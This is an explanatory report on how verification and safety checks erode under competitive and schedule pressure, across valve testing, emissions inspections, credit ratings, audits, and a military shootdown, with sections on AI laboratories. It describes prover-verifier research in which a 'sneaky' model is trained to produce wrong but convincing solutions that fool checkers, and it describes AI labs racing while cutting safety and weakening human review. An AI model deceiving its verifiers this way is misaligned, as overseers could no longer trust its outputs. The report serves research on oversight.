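# How costly verification practices erode under commercial and schedule pressure

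## What verification costs and why it comes under pressure

Aircraft makers, drug companies, banks and software firms check their products and decisions before anyone relies on them. Many of these checks are slow and expensive. Engineers test parts to destruction, inspectors shut down machines to look inside them, and analysts rebuild a colleague's calculation from scratch. A firm that does this work often competes with firms that do less of it. Evidence on whether the checks survive when rivals move faster comes from spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power, medicine, finance and software, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question.

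### Terms

A *verification practice* is a routine check that a product or decision meets its requirements, such as an inspection, test, review or independent analysis. At an imaginary factory that makes valves for gas pipelines, for example, technicians hold every valve at high pressure for an hour before it ships.

*Legibility* is the degree to which people can follow how a system or result came about and why it works. A valve is legible if an engineer who did not help design it can trace, from the drawings and calculations, why it holds. The *legibility tax* is the extra time or money a maker spends, or the performance it gives up, to keep its work legible. For example, a factory gives up performance when it rejects a lighter valve designed by computer search because none of its engineers can explain why the shape is strong enough.

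*Production pressure* is the push from schedules, budgets and competitors to deliver sooner or more cheaply, as when a pipeline builder threatens to buy elsewhere unless the valves arrive by Friday. Canada's energy regulator, in *Demands & Pressures*, attributes it to leaders who overvalue output and keep emphasizing workload, schedule or budget. Leaders are often a source of the pressure, but a customer or budget office is usually pressing them too.

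*Erosion* happens when a verification practice weakens in actual use, whether or not the written rule changes. The factory's test has eroded if technicians cut it from an hour to ten minutes in busy weeks while the manual still requires an hour.

### Four costs of a check

The most obvious cost of verification is the technicians, test benches, computing time and outside reviewers it uses. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, estimates the cost of making one AI system behave as people intend. His rough guess is that this work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He says most of the expense did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of a larger model. The cost of item-by-item checks, by contrast,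 grows with the number of items, so testing twice as many valves takes twice as many hours on the bench.

Delay is the time a product spends waiting to be checked. It can be long even when the check takes little labour, since one technician watching a gauge can hold up a whole shipment. Leike recalls that aligning GPT-3, from collecting examples to human evaluation, took about nine months, and that OpenAI later needed about three because it could reuse data and code. Practice can evidently shorten a procedure without removing its essential steps. But he warns that the time saving will not carry over to models too capable for the same techniques.

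Forgone designs are those that would have worked better but that nobody could check. AI research has produced measurements of this loss. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model (a system that generates text) to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became accurate, but people working under time limits found its solutions hard to judge. They then added a smaller model, the verifier, to score how convincing each solution was. In its "helpful" role, the large model was rewarded for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for ones that were wrong and convincing. The researchers retrained the verifier on the results and repeated the cycle.

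Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at catching the sneaky ones. The legible model got fewer problems right than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax, a phrase they credit to Leike. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60 per cent for the legible model and 80 per cent for the other.

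The size of that tax can vary with the training method. Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form a verifier can check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, while a model they trained in roughly the older way was right 22.3 per cent of the time. The models were small and the mathematics easy, and Kim and Lee ran no trials with human readers, so they tested accuracy but not human understanding. The translator also has to match only the solver's final answer, so a reader could confirm the answer without knowing how the solver reached it, and that knowledge is half of legibility as defined above.

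The last cost of verification is dealing with the faults it finds. When a check turns one up, somebody has to redesign the part, stop the line, warn the customer or tell the regulator. Checking takes labour and time whether or not it works, but this cost rises with the quality of the check, which gives people a reason not to look or not to record what they saw. *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (2013) found that employees had experienced 2.84 workplace accidents each on average and reported 0.49, so about five in six went unreported. Employees who felt more production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them. This is a correlation, and badly run workplaces may simply have both heavy production pressure and poor reporting. Still, it suggests that an organization under pressure should be wary of its own records when they show few problems.

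### Which costs competition magnifies

Suppose a firm needs four weeks and $200,000 to test a new product that will bring in $1 million a week for 100 weeks. The $200,000 does not depend on whether the firm has rivals, but the cost of the delay does. With no rivals, testing delays the $100 million of sales by four weeks, which costs about $400,000 at 5 per cent annual interest. If a rival's better product will end sales on a fixed date, the firm loses four weeks of sales, worth $4 million, and more if early customers tend to stay with whoever served them first.

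Delay is therefore the burden that competition increases most directly, and even a cheap check can be at a disadvantage if it is slow. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates safety methods separately on cost, performance and date, meaning how soon each would be ready. It rates value learning, the idea of training AI systems to have human values, as strong on performance and fairly good on cost but weak on date, because getting it right would probably take longer, so the method suits a world that changes slowly enough to allow the wait.

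Commercial and schedule pressure has the next largest effect on the cost of giving up designs that are hard to verify. Customers can see that a rival's valve is lighter, or that its software answers more questions correctly, but they can't as easily see that nobody understands why. Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance loss could be prohibitive in the market for language models, where switching supplier costs little. Pressure raises the cost of unwelcome findings indirectly, because a repair costs more when it means missing a launch. The cost of labour changes least. As long as every firm employs testers, prices can cover their wages, which become a handicap only when a rival lets its testers go.

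Rivalry can also favour checking if buyers can recognize and reward it, but often they cannot, for reasons studied in the economics of hidden quality. Some work also faces no market competition. Leike argues that AI systems doing alignment research could bear a very large performance tax, since nobody is choosing between them and a competitor's product. If the research would cost 1 per cent of the budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to only 11 per cent. He makes no such allowance for time. If alignment research falls behind, the alternative is to slow or pause AI development, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate. The exemption also does not cover research meant to make a lab's next model more capable, because there the lab is racing its competitors.

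The pressure would remain even without competitors. Leike points out that a company with no rivals still loses revenue each day it delays if customers would pay for the unaligned model. Public agencies also have launch dates and budgets. *Production pressures*, from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, describes pressure on anaesthetists to proceed in unsafe ways and links such work pressure to errors and workarounds.

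### Three forms of erosion

Managers can repeal a verification rule. If a valve factory removes the pressure test from its manual, anyone who reads the manual can see that the valves ship without it. The change has a date and usually a signature, so outsiders can object to it. Repeal may also do no harm, because some tests never catch anything and a cheaper test may catch the same faults. The practice has eroded only if faults that it would have caught now get through.

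A rule can also stay in place while people stop following it. Technicians shorten the test or sign for valves they did not test, and no document records a decision to do so. One warning sign listed in *Demands & Pressures* is that leaders become less strict about procedures when work falls behind schedule. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight capacity (the expertise, staff and tools available for checking) from the oversight that an organization actually achieves. An organization can have plenty of capacity but do little checking in order to save money or time, and its budget and organization chart would look much the same whether or not the checks were done.

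Erosion is hardest to detect when everybody follows the rule but the check no longer tests what it was meant to test. For example, a factory may still hold each valve at the old test pressure for a full hour, although its customers now run their pipelines at a higher one. The manual may now allow a small leak where it used to fail any valve that leaked, or the tester may have begun reporting to the sales manager. An auditor who compares the manual with the logbook will find that they agree. To find the problem, the auditor has to ask whether a bad valve would fail the test.

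Kirchner and colleagues describe a verifier that assigns every solution a score *v* from 0 to 1. They call its check *complete* if the helpful model's solutions are all correct and all receive *v* = 1, and *sound* if every incorrect solution receives *v* = 0, including those from a model that is trying to deceive it. Real checks only approximate these properties. A factory test, like a trained verifier, can reject good items or accept bad ones. If a good valve fails, the factory loses a sale that week and someone will complain, whereas a bad valve that passes causes no loss until it leaks, perhaps years later and under another manager. Production pressure therefore tends to weaken soundness first, and the falling rejection rate can be mistaken for an improvement in quality.

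### Why AI laboratories raise the question now

AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Google puts the figure at 75 per cent of its new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude studied how each task gets done and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the measurement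 itself relies largely on AI.

People need time to understand all this work, and a laboratory could cut that step. Doing so would save labour and time, let the laboratory keep designs that nobody can explain, and spare it some unwelcome findings. Anthropic already describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, just as automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions for them to review. They are also hopeful, because AI systems leave extensive logs and can do some of the checking. When Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would remove the decision from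 routine cost-cutting. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as one in which laboratories would adopt common limits on their models and commit not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

### The mechanisms

Verification can begin to erode in the market, where buyers who cannot judge quality pay too little for it, or on the shop floor, where small daily adjustments move work closer to the limit of safety. NASA came to accept warning signs from its O-ring seals and its foam insulation. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of its checking on the 737 MAX, and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio postponed an inspection. Drug regulators approved medicines using measures that give results sooner than survival does. Banks before 2008 relied on ratings and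 on models that nobody challenged, and commercial software firms after 2000 gave up much of their written specification. Forgetting contributes to erosion in all of these cases, since rules made after a disaster tend to loosen as the disaster recedes. The US Navy's submarine safety and reactor programmes also faced schedule and budget pressure but kept their slow checks, which makes them the most useful contrast for AI laboratories.

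## Why competition underpays for quality that buyers cannot see

### When a check pays for itself

A firm that cares only about money pays for a check if the check saves it more than it costs. The saving counts only the harm that would fall on the firm itself, and the cost includes any sales it loses while it waits for the result. The check is worth buying when

*reduction in the chance of a defect × size of the harm × share of the harm the firm bears > cost of the check + sales lost to delay.*

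Consider again the product that brings in $1 million a week and needs a four-week, $200,000 test. Suppose the test cuts the chance of a defect that would do $100 million of damage from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. On average the test prevents $2 million of damage, ten times its price. Whether the firm runs it depends on how much of that damage the firm would bear through lawsuits, recalls and lost customers, and on what the delay costs.

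| Situation | Cost of delay | Check plus delay | Share of harm above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fits into launch preparations | none | $0.2 million | 10% |
| Four weeks' delay, no rival | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | 30% |
| One week's delay, rival will end sales on a fixed date | $1 million | $1.2 million | 60% |
| Four weeks' delay, same rival | $4 million | $4.2 million | never pays |

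A firm that bears half the harm runs the test in the first two situations and skips it in the others. With a rival and a four-week wait, even a firm that bears all the harm skips the test. These figures count lost sales at full value, which assumes that extra units cost nothing to make. That is roughly true of software, but a valve maker that keeps 25 cents of each sales dollar would lose only $1 million in four weeks, and would test if it bore more than 60 per cent of the harm.

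Two things limit the firm's share of the benefit from testing. A company with $30 million in assets cannot pay for more than 30 per cent of a $100 million accident. The firm also gains from the harm its customers avoid only if they know about the test. Suppose a $600,000 test would prevent $2 million in expected damage, of which the firm would bear $400,000, its customers $1 million and people living near the pipeline $600,000. If customers could see that the product had passed, a firm with no rival could charge them up to $1 million more, which together with the $400,000 it saves directly would easily cover the test. If they can't see it, the firm gains only $400,000 and doesn't test. The neighbours' $600,000 doesn't affect the decision in either case because they aren't buying the product.

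### Hidden quality and the price of a good name

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes markets, such as the one for used cars, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find it too low and keep them, so the average quality falls and buyers lower their offers again. In the extreme case only the worst cars are sold, although many buyers would gladly have paid for a good one. A factory that tests its valves is in the same position as the owner of a good car. It has higher costs than a factory that doesn't test, but it gets the same price.

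The threat of losing customers does not stop a firm from selling bad valves if competition has pushed the price of good ones down to what they cost to make. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, reach this result by assuming that no court enforces promises and managers place no value on honesty. The other conditions favour reputation as much as possible. Buyers share information at no cost, so a firm that cheats once loses all its future sales of high-quality goods. But an honest firm earns nothing above its costs at that price, so it gives up nothing when its customers leave, and it can make a quick profit by selling a cheap product at the better one's price. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality.

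When the price is above cost, an honest firm earns a profit every period, and it stays honest as long as one period's profit from cheating is less than (1 + *r*)/*r* times one period's profit from honesty, where *r* is the interest rate. At 5 per cent the multiple is 21, so the condition is easy to meet unless a cheating firm can expand its output enormously. Investment in a brand or in specialized equipment that the firm cannot resell also discourages cheating, because the firm loses that investment if its customers leave. Klein and Leffler trace the idea back to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people had to trust them with precious metal.

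How large must the margin be? Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived a formula:

*p*(*q*) = *c*(*q*) + *r* [*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀)]

Suppose a tested valve costs $120 to make and an untested one, the lowest quality on the market, costs $100. If buyers learn the difference after a year and interest is 5 per cent, the tested valve must sell for $121 to make testing worthwhile for the seller. The $1 margin is a year's interest on the $20 cost of the test. If buyers need 20 years, compound interest raises the margin to about $33 and the price to about $153. Defects that are hard to spot also raise the margin. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance each year of learning the true quality, the margin must be $10.

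The premium is therefore largest where failures take longest to appear, and price competition tends to remove it. In theory, buyers should distrust a maker that offers "tested" valves for $125, since it has too little to lose by skipping the test, but a purchasing department with a budget to meet may simply take the lower price. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) argues that the premium also repays sellers for building their reputation, because a newcomer must sell good products cheaply until buyers trust it. A firm with little money may not survive that period.

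A legal minimum standard makes reputation cheaper to sustain. If regulation raises the cost of the worst permitted valve from $100 to $110, a seller who cheats saves only $10 per valve, and the 20-year margin falls by half. Buyers who wanted the cheapest valve are worse off. But without such a standard, reputation is only a partial remedy, because it rewards good work after a delay. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that when sellers choose their quality once and for all, any quality level that matches buyers' expectations is lower than the level sellers would choose if buyers could see quality.

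The same problem exists inside a firm, where managers take the place of buyers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides effort between work the employer can measure well and work it can measure badly or not at all. A bonus for the measured work draws effort away from the rest, and the employer can end up worse off than if it had paid a flat wage. The manager at the valve factory can count valves shipped but can't measure how closely a technician watched the gauge, so a bonus for each valve shipped encourages the technician to watch it less closely. Similarly, when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a language model only for correct answers, people then struggled to judge its solutions. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests paying fixed wages for such work, or giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

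### A race in which everyone bears the harm

Hidden quality lowers the left side of the inequality. Rivalry can also prevent a check by raising the right side through delay, even when the people deciding would suffer the full harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this case for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but the mathematics applies to any race with a large prize for finishing first.

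Each of *n* teams has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

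If no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, the equilibrium is easy to derive. A team that trims its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. Against this, the team runs the extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at total safety if μ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

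| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Knowledge of capabilities increases it compared with complete ignorance, because a team that learns it is weak gambles on speed, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

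The numbers mean little, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real race. The model also gives the whole prize to one winner, whereas a company that launches second in an ordinary market, including the present market for AI models, can usually still sell something. But the model does show that full exposure to the harm does not guarantee caution. Every team loses everything in a disaster and cuts its precautions anyway, like the firm in the last row of the first table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims. They add that secrecy might lower the risk in some cases but makes agreements harder to reach.

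### Three markets for checks

The clearest evidence from working markets comes from those where checking is itself the product. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars. Owners whose car failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

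Each extra garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after Bennett and colleagues allowed for the car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because only 7 per cent of cars fail, one more competitor meant that roughly one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed. New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did.

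Garages do not choose their locations at random, so districts with many garages may differ from others in ways the data miss. Two comparisons make it less likely that such differences explain the higher pass rates there. First, pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at facilities that test only their own fleets, such as those of utilities and city governments, which have no customers to lose. Second, competition raised pass rates for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. The older cars could pass with two self-checks incomplete and the newer ones with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars.

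In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder examined an earlier change in emissions rules. More than half of the vehicles that the tighter standard put at risk of failing passed as soon as it took effect. Tightening the written rule had little effect on many inspections.

Credit rating agencies are also paid by the borrowers they check. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors read the grade for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how the two older agencies reacted.

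Their ratings rose where Fitch grew. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after controlling for each firm's finances. The ratings also became less informative. Firms rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. The link between ratings and the interest that bond buyers demanded weakened by about a third.

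Becker and Milbourn considered other explanations but found that Fitch had not grown faster in booming industries. Borrowers had not become harder to judge either, since ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before. They favour the explanation in Klein and Leffler's model, that an agency expecting smaller future profits has less reason to protect its reputation. The causal claim remains in dispute. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the corporate market with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Results for government debt are also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share and lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn's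 data do not cover ratings of mortgage securities, which failed badly in 2008.

The New York and Fitch studies were observational, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed an audit market in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

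The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which got a new audit system for two years. Under it, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, in which factories paid their auditors, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system reduced such false readings by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the factory was not paying them. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced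 the heaviest penalties.

This was a randomized trial, so it is much stronger evidence of cause than the other two studies. However, it cannot separate the effects of random assignment, higher pay, repeat measurements and bonuses, because it introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher pay without improving their work. Even with repeat measurements, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency unless they were randomly assigned.

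### Where competition raised quality

Competition can improve or damage quality that buyers find hard to judge, and studies of English hospitals in two different decades found opposite effects. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital and the government paid a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that patients were then less likely to die where hospitals faced more potential competition, and that treatment cost no more. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from health-service purchasers and could bargain over price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals in competitive areas cut their waiting times, which purchasers could see, while more of their heart-attack patients died. The 1990s result is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

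Fixed prices alone cannot explain the better result in hospitals, because New York also fixed the price of an emissions test. When prices are fixed, rivals compete on whatever the person choosing cares about. Patients want to survive their operations, so hospitals gain by doing them well, but drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage drivers choose.

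In finance, too, the person who pays is not always the person who relies on the answer. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition among stock analysts had positive effects. Analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, and their short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. Many bonds, however, mature ten or 20 years after their first rating, so a careless rating can go unnoticed for most of that time.

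Insurance ratings fit this pattern less well. When Standard & Poor's began competing with A.M. Best, until then the only agency rating insurers, ratings became more informative, according to Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, as reported by Becker and Milbourn. A second opinion may help more than a third, or a newcomer may need to prove itself by being stricter, though New York's garages did the opposite. Some theory also favours competition, since customers can punish a bad seller only if they have somewhere else to go. Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) models buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using a product. Better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

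Word of mouth works only when people have results to report. A patient's family knows within weeks whether an operation went well, and a driver knows at once whether the car passed inspection. But an airline passenger or someone living near a pipeline may not learn for decades that a firm skipped an inspection, and in the meantime that firm has lower costs and delivers earlier.

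## How everyday adaptation moves work toward the limit of safety

A firm can stop doing proper inspections without anyone deciding to stop. Staff adjust their work every day to get it done, and Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how those adjustments can lead to an accident. He drew on several decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

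Rasmussen's starting point is that people almost never follow written instructions to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several under way and must choose the order, timing and method. Civil servants can go on strike just by working according to the rules. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, which he considers quite rational given their workload and the time they have.

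### Three boundaries, one of them hidden

Rasmussen represents an organization's way of working as a point inside a space with three boundaries. If the point crosses the economic boundary, the organization goes broke. If it crosses the workload boundary, the job becomes more than the staff will bear. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, an accident can happen.

The point moves because people keep trying slightly different ways of doing things. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. On their own they would have no overall direction, but managers favour the ones that cost less and workers favour the ones that take less effort, so those tend to stick. Work gradually moves away from bankruptcy and overload, which takes it toward the safety boundary.

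Managers can see in their accounts when they are nearing the economic boundary, and workers feel overloaded by the end of a shift. The safety boundary gives no such warning, especially in a plant with several layers of defence. If a technician skips one check, the other defences still hold and nothing happens. How much one person can safely skip also depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which that person usually can't see. A manager with a budget to meet sees a safety margin that nobody has ever needed as waste. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time when pressure to cut costs dominates.

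His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Managers had also put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth, which changed the docking procedure. Each department was trying to run its own part of the business cheaply, and none could easily see how the decisions combined.

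### How long a shrinking test looks safe

Suppose one valve a month at the imaginary factory has a hidden crack. Under pressure, a cracked valve starts to leak after six minutes on average, and its chance of leaking in the next minute stays the same however long it has already held. It passes a test of *T* minutes with probability exp(−*T*/6), so the one-hour test misses about one in 22,000. Suppose also that technicians shorten the test by 30 seconds every month. A leak in the last 12 minutes of the test counts as a near miss, since a somewhat shorter test would have passed the valve.

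| Time since the cuts began | Length of test | Cracked valves that pass | Chance of any near miss so far | Chance a cracked valve has shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 42 minutes | 1 in 1,100 | 7% | 1% |
| 5 years | 30 minutes | 1 in 150 | 42% | 8% |
| 6 years | 24 minutes | 1 in 55 | 78% | 21% |
| 7 years | 18 minutes | 1 in 20 | 99% | 47% |

The factory will probably go more than five years without a near miss, and it will go about seven before it ships a cracked valve. If that valve takes three years to leak in a customer's pipeline, the factory's record stays clean for about a decade. The chance that a cracked valve ships before any near miss is about one in seven.

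People do learn from near misses, so suppose the manager adds six minutes to the test after each one, enough to undo a year of cuts. The test settles at a little under half an hour, with an average of one near miss a year. There are 6.4 near misses for every cracked valve that passes, so the factory ships a cracked valve about every 6.4 years. If technicians record only one near miss in three, it ships one about every two years. A factory that started with a 90-minute test would have five more quiet years before reaching the same rate.

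Rasmussen expects real organizations to use up extra margin similarly, and he cites anti-lock car brakes as a case where people adapt to the added safety. He thinks safety campaigns can hold work back from the boundary, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. The valve factory could easily make its boundary visible by having technicians record the minute at which each cracked valve leaked instead of just marking it as failed. Within a year, a dozen entries would give a rough idea of how long the test needs to be. The factory might then choose 42 minutes, which lets a cracked valve through about once in 90 years and saves 18 minutes on every test.

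These numbers depend on cracked valves turning up regularly and on a simple leak pattern. A plant guarding against a rare explosion has no monthly sample of failures to learn from.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

Drift can happen without commercial pressure. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees, and flew under the control of an AWACS, a radar plane that directs other aircraft. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organizational researcher Scott Snook attributed the shootdown to "practical drift", the slow uncoupling of everyday practice from written procedure.

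*Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, describes his four stages. They depend on whether units rely closely on one another and whether people follow the rules or the demands of the task.

- *Designed*: planners assume that units will depend closely on one another, and write strict rules to coordinate them.
- *Engineered*: people follow the rules, although in daily work the units seldom affect each other.
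- *Applied*: people have replaced the rules with whatever works locally. This can last for years, and each group assumes that the others still follow the original rules.
- *Failed*: an unusual event suddenly makes the units depend on one another, and their different practices collide.

Managers then tend to tighten the rules, which in Snook's view sets up more drift, because strict rules fit daily work badly.

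The operation had plenty of rules for preventing such an accident. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that officials had designed the flight rules specifically to slow down any confrontation. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, explain why several departures from the rules made sense to the people involved. Together the two accounts give this picture:

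| Rule or normal procedure | Practice | Local reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Helicopters could enter first | They made frequent trips to a base just inside the zone |
| Aircraft in the zone use its radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for the route in | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios |
| The daily flight schedule gives flying times | It listed helicopters "as required" | Their schedules were uncertain |
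| Pilots report unidentified aircraft to the command officer on the AWACS | The F-15 pilots did not | They had reason to think he was listening |

That morning the F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters. The pilots believed from their briefings that no friendly helicopters were there. They picked up two slow aircraft on radar, got no reliable reply to their electronic identification signals and twice reported the contact to the AWACS. Its crew knew the Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell them. Each fighter then made one pass, too fast and too far away to make out the markings. The leader decided that the helicopters were Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the leader took it as a yes.

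Warnings preceded the shootdown. In October 1993, according to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. They asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but got new radios only after the shootdown. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an order from the AWACS command officer to break off an interception. The director of operations told the F-15 representative that the command officer's word was final and that pilots must follow the written rules. GAO found that this incident was well known among the fighter crews, yet the two pilots did not report the unidentified helicopters to the command officer. Every near miss in the valve example restores part of the margin, but these warnings did not.

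The case only partly fits Snook's stages, because commanders had approved much of the departure from the rules. They had granted an official exception to the fighter sweep, and the operation's commander testified that staff had told him the helicopters used a separate frequency for safety. But the fighter pilots didn't know about the exception, and Black Hawks weren't on their list of aircraft that required switching to ordinary radio mode. So at least part of the collision came from authorized changes that nobody passed on to the units relying on the old rule.

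The helicopters also used the wrong identification code, which looks like a clear example of drift but may have made little difference. The official investigation attributed the missing reply to the wrong code. GAO disagreed, citing an Air Force analysis that the F-15s should have received a reply in some of their checks whatever code the helicopters used.

Leveson and colleagues report that the task force commander blamed the pilots' haste partly on the imminent arrival of F-16s, whose pilots might have claimed the victory. Officials told GAO that rivalry between the two groups had grown more intense. Even without commercial competition, the pilots may have felt that a slow check would let someone else claim the victory.

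### Prediction or hindsight

Rasmussen supports his model with court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Such reports leave out organizations that drifted and then corrected themselves, and those that worked near the boundary for years without harm, which makes drift look more certain to end in disaster than it may be. Hindsight adds to the problem, since anyone who knows that a ferry capsized will read each earlier saving as a step toward the capsizing. One official familiar with the shootdown investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. An investigator would need the count for an ordinary day on which everyone landed safely to know whether that is a lot.

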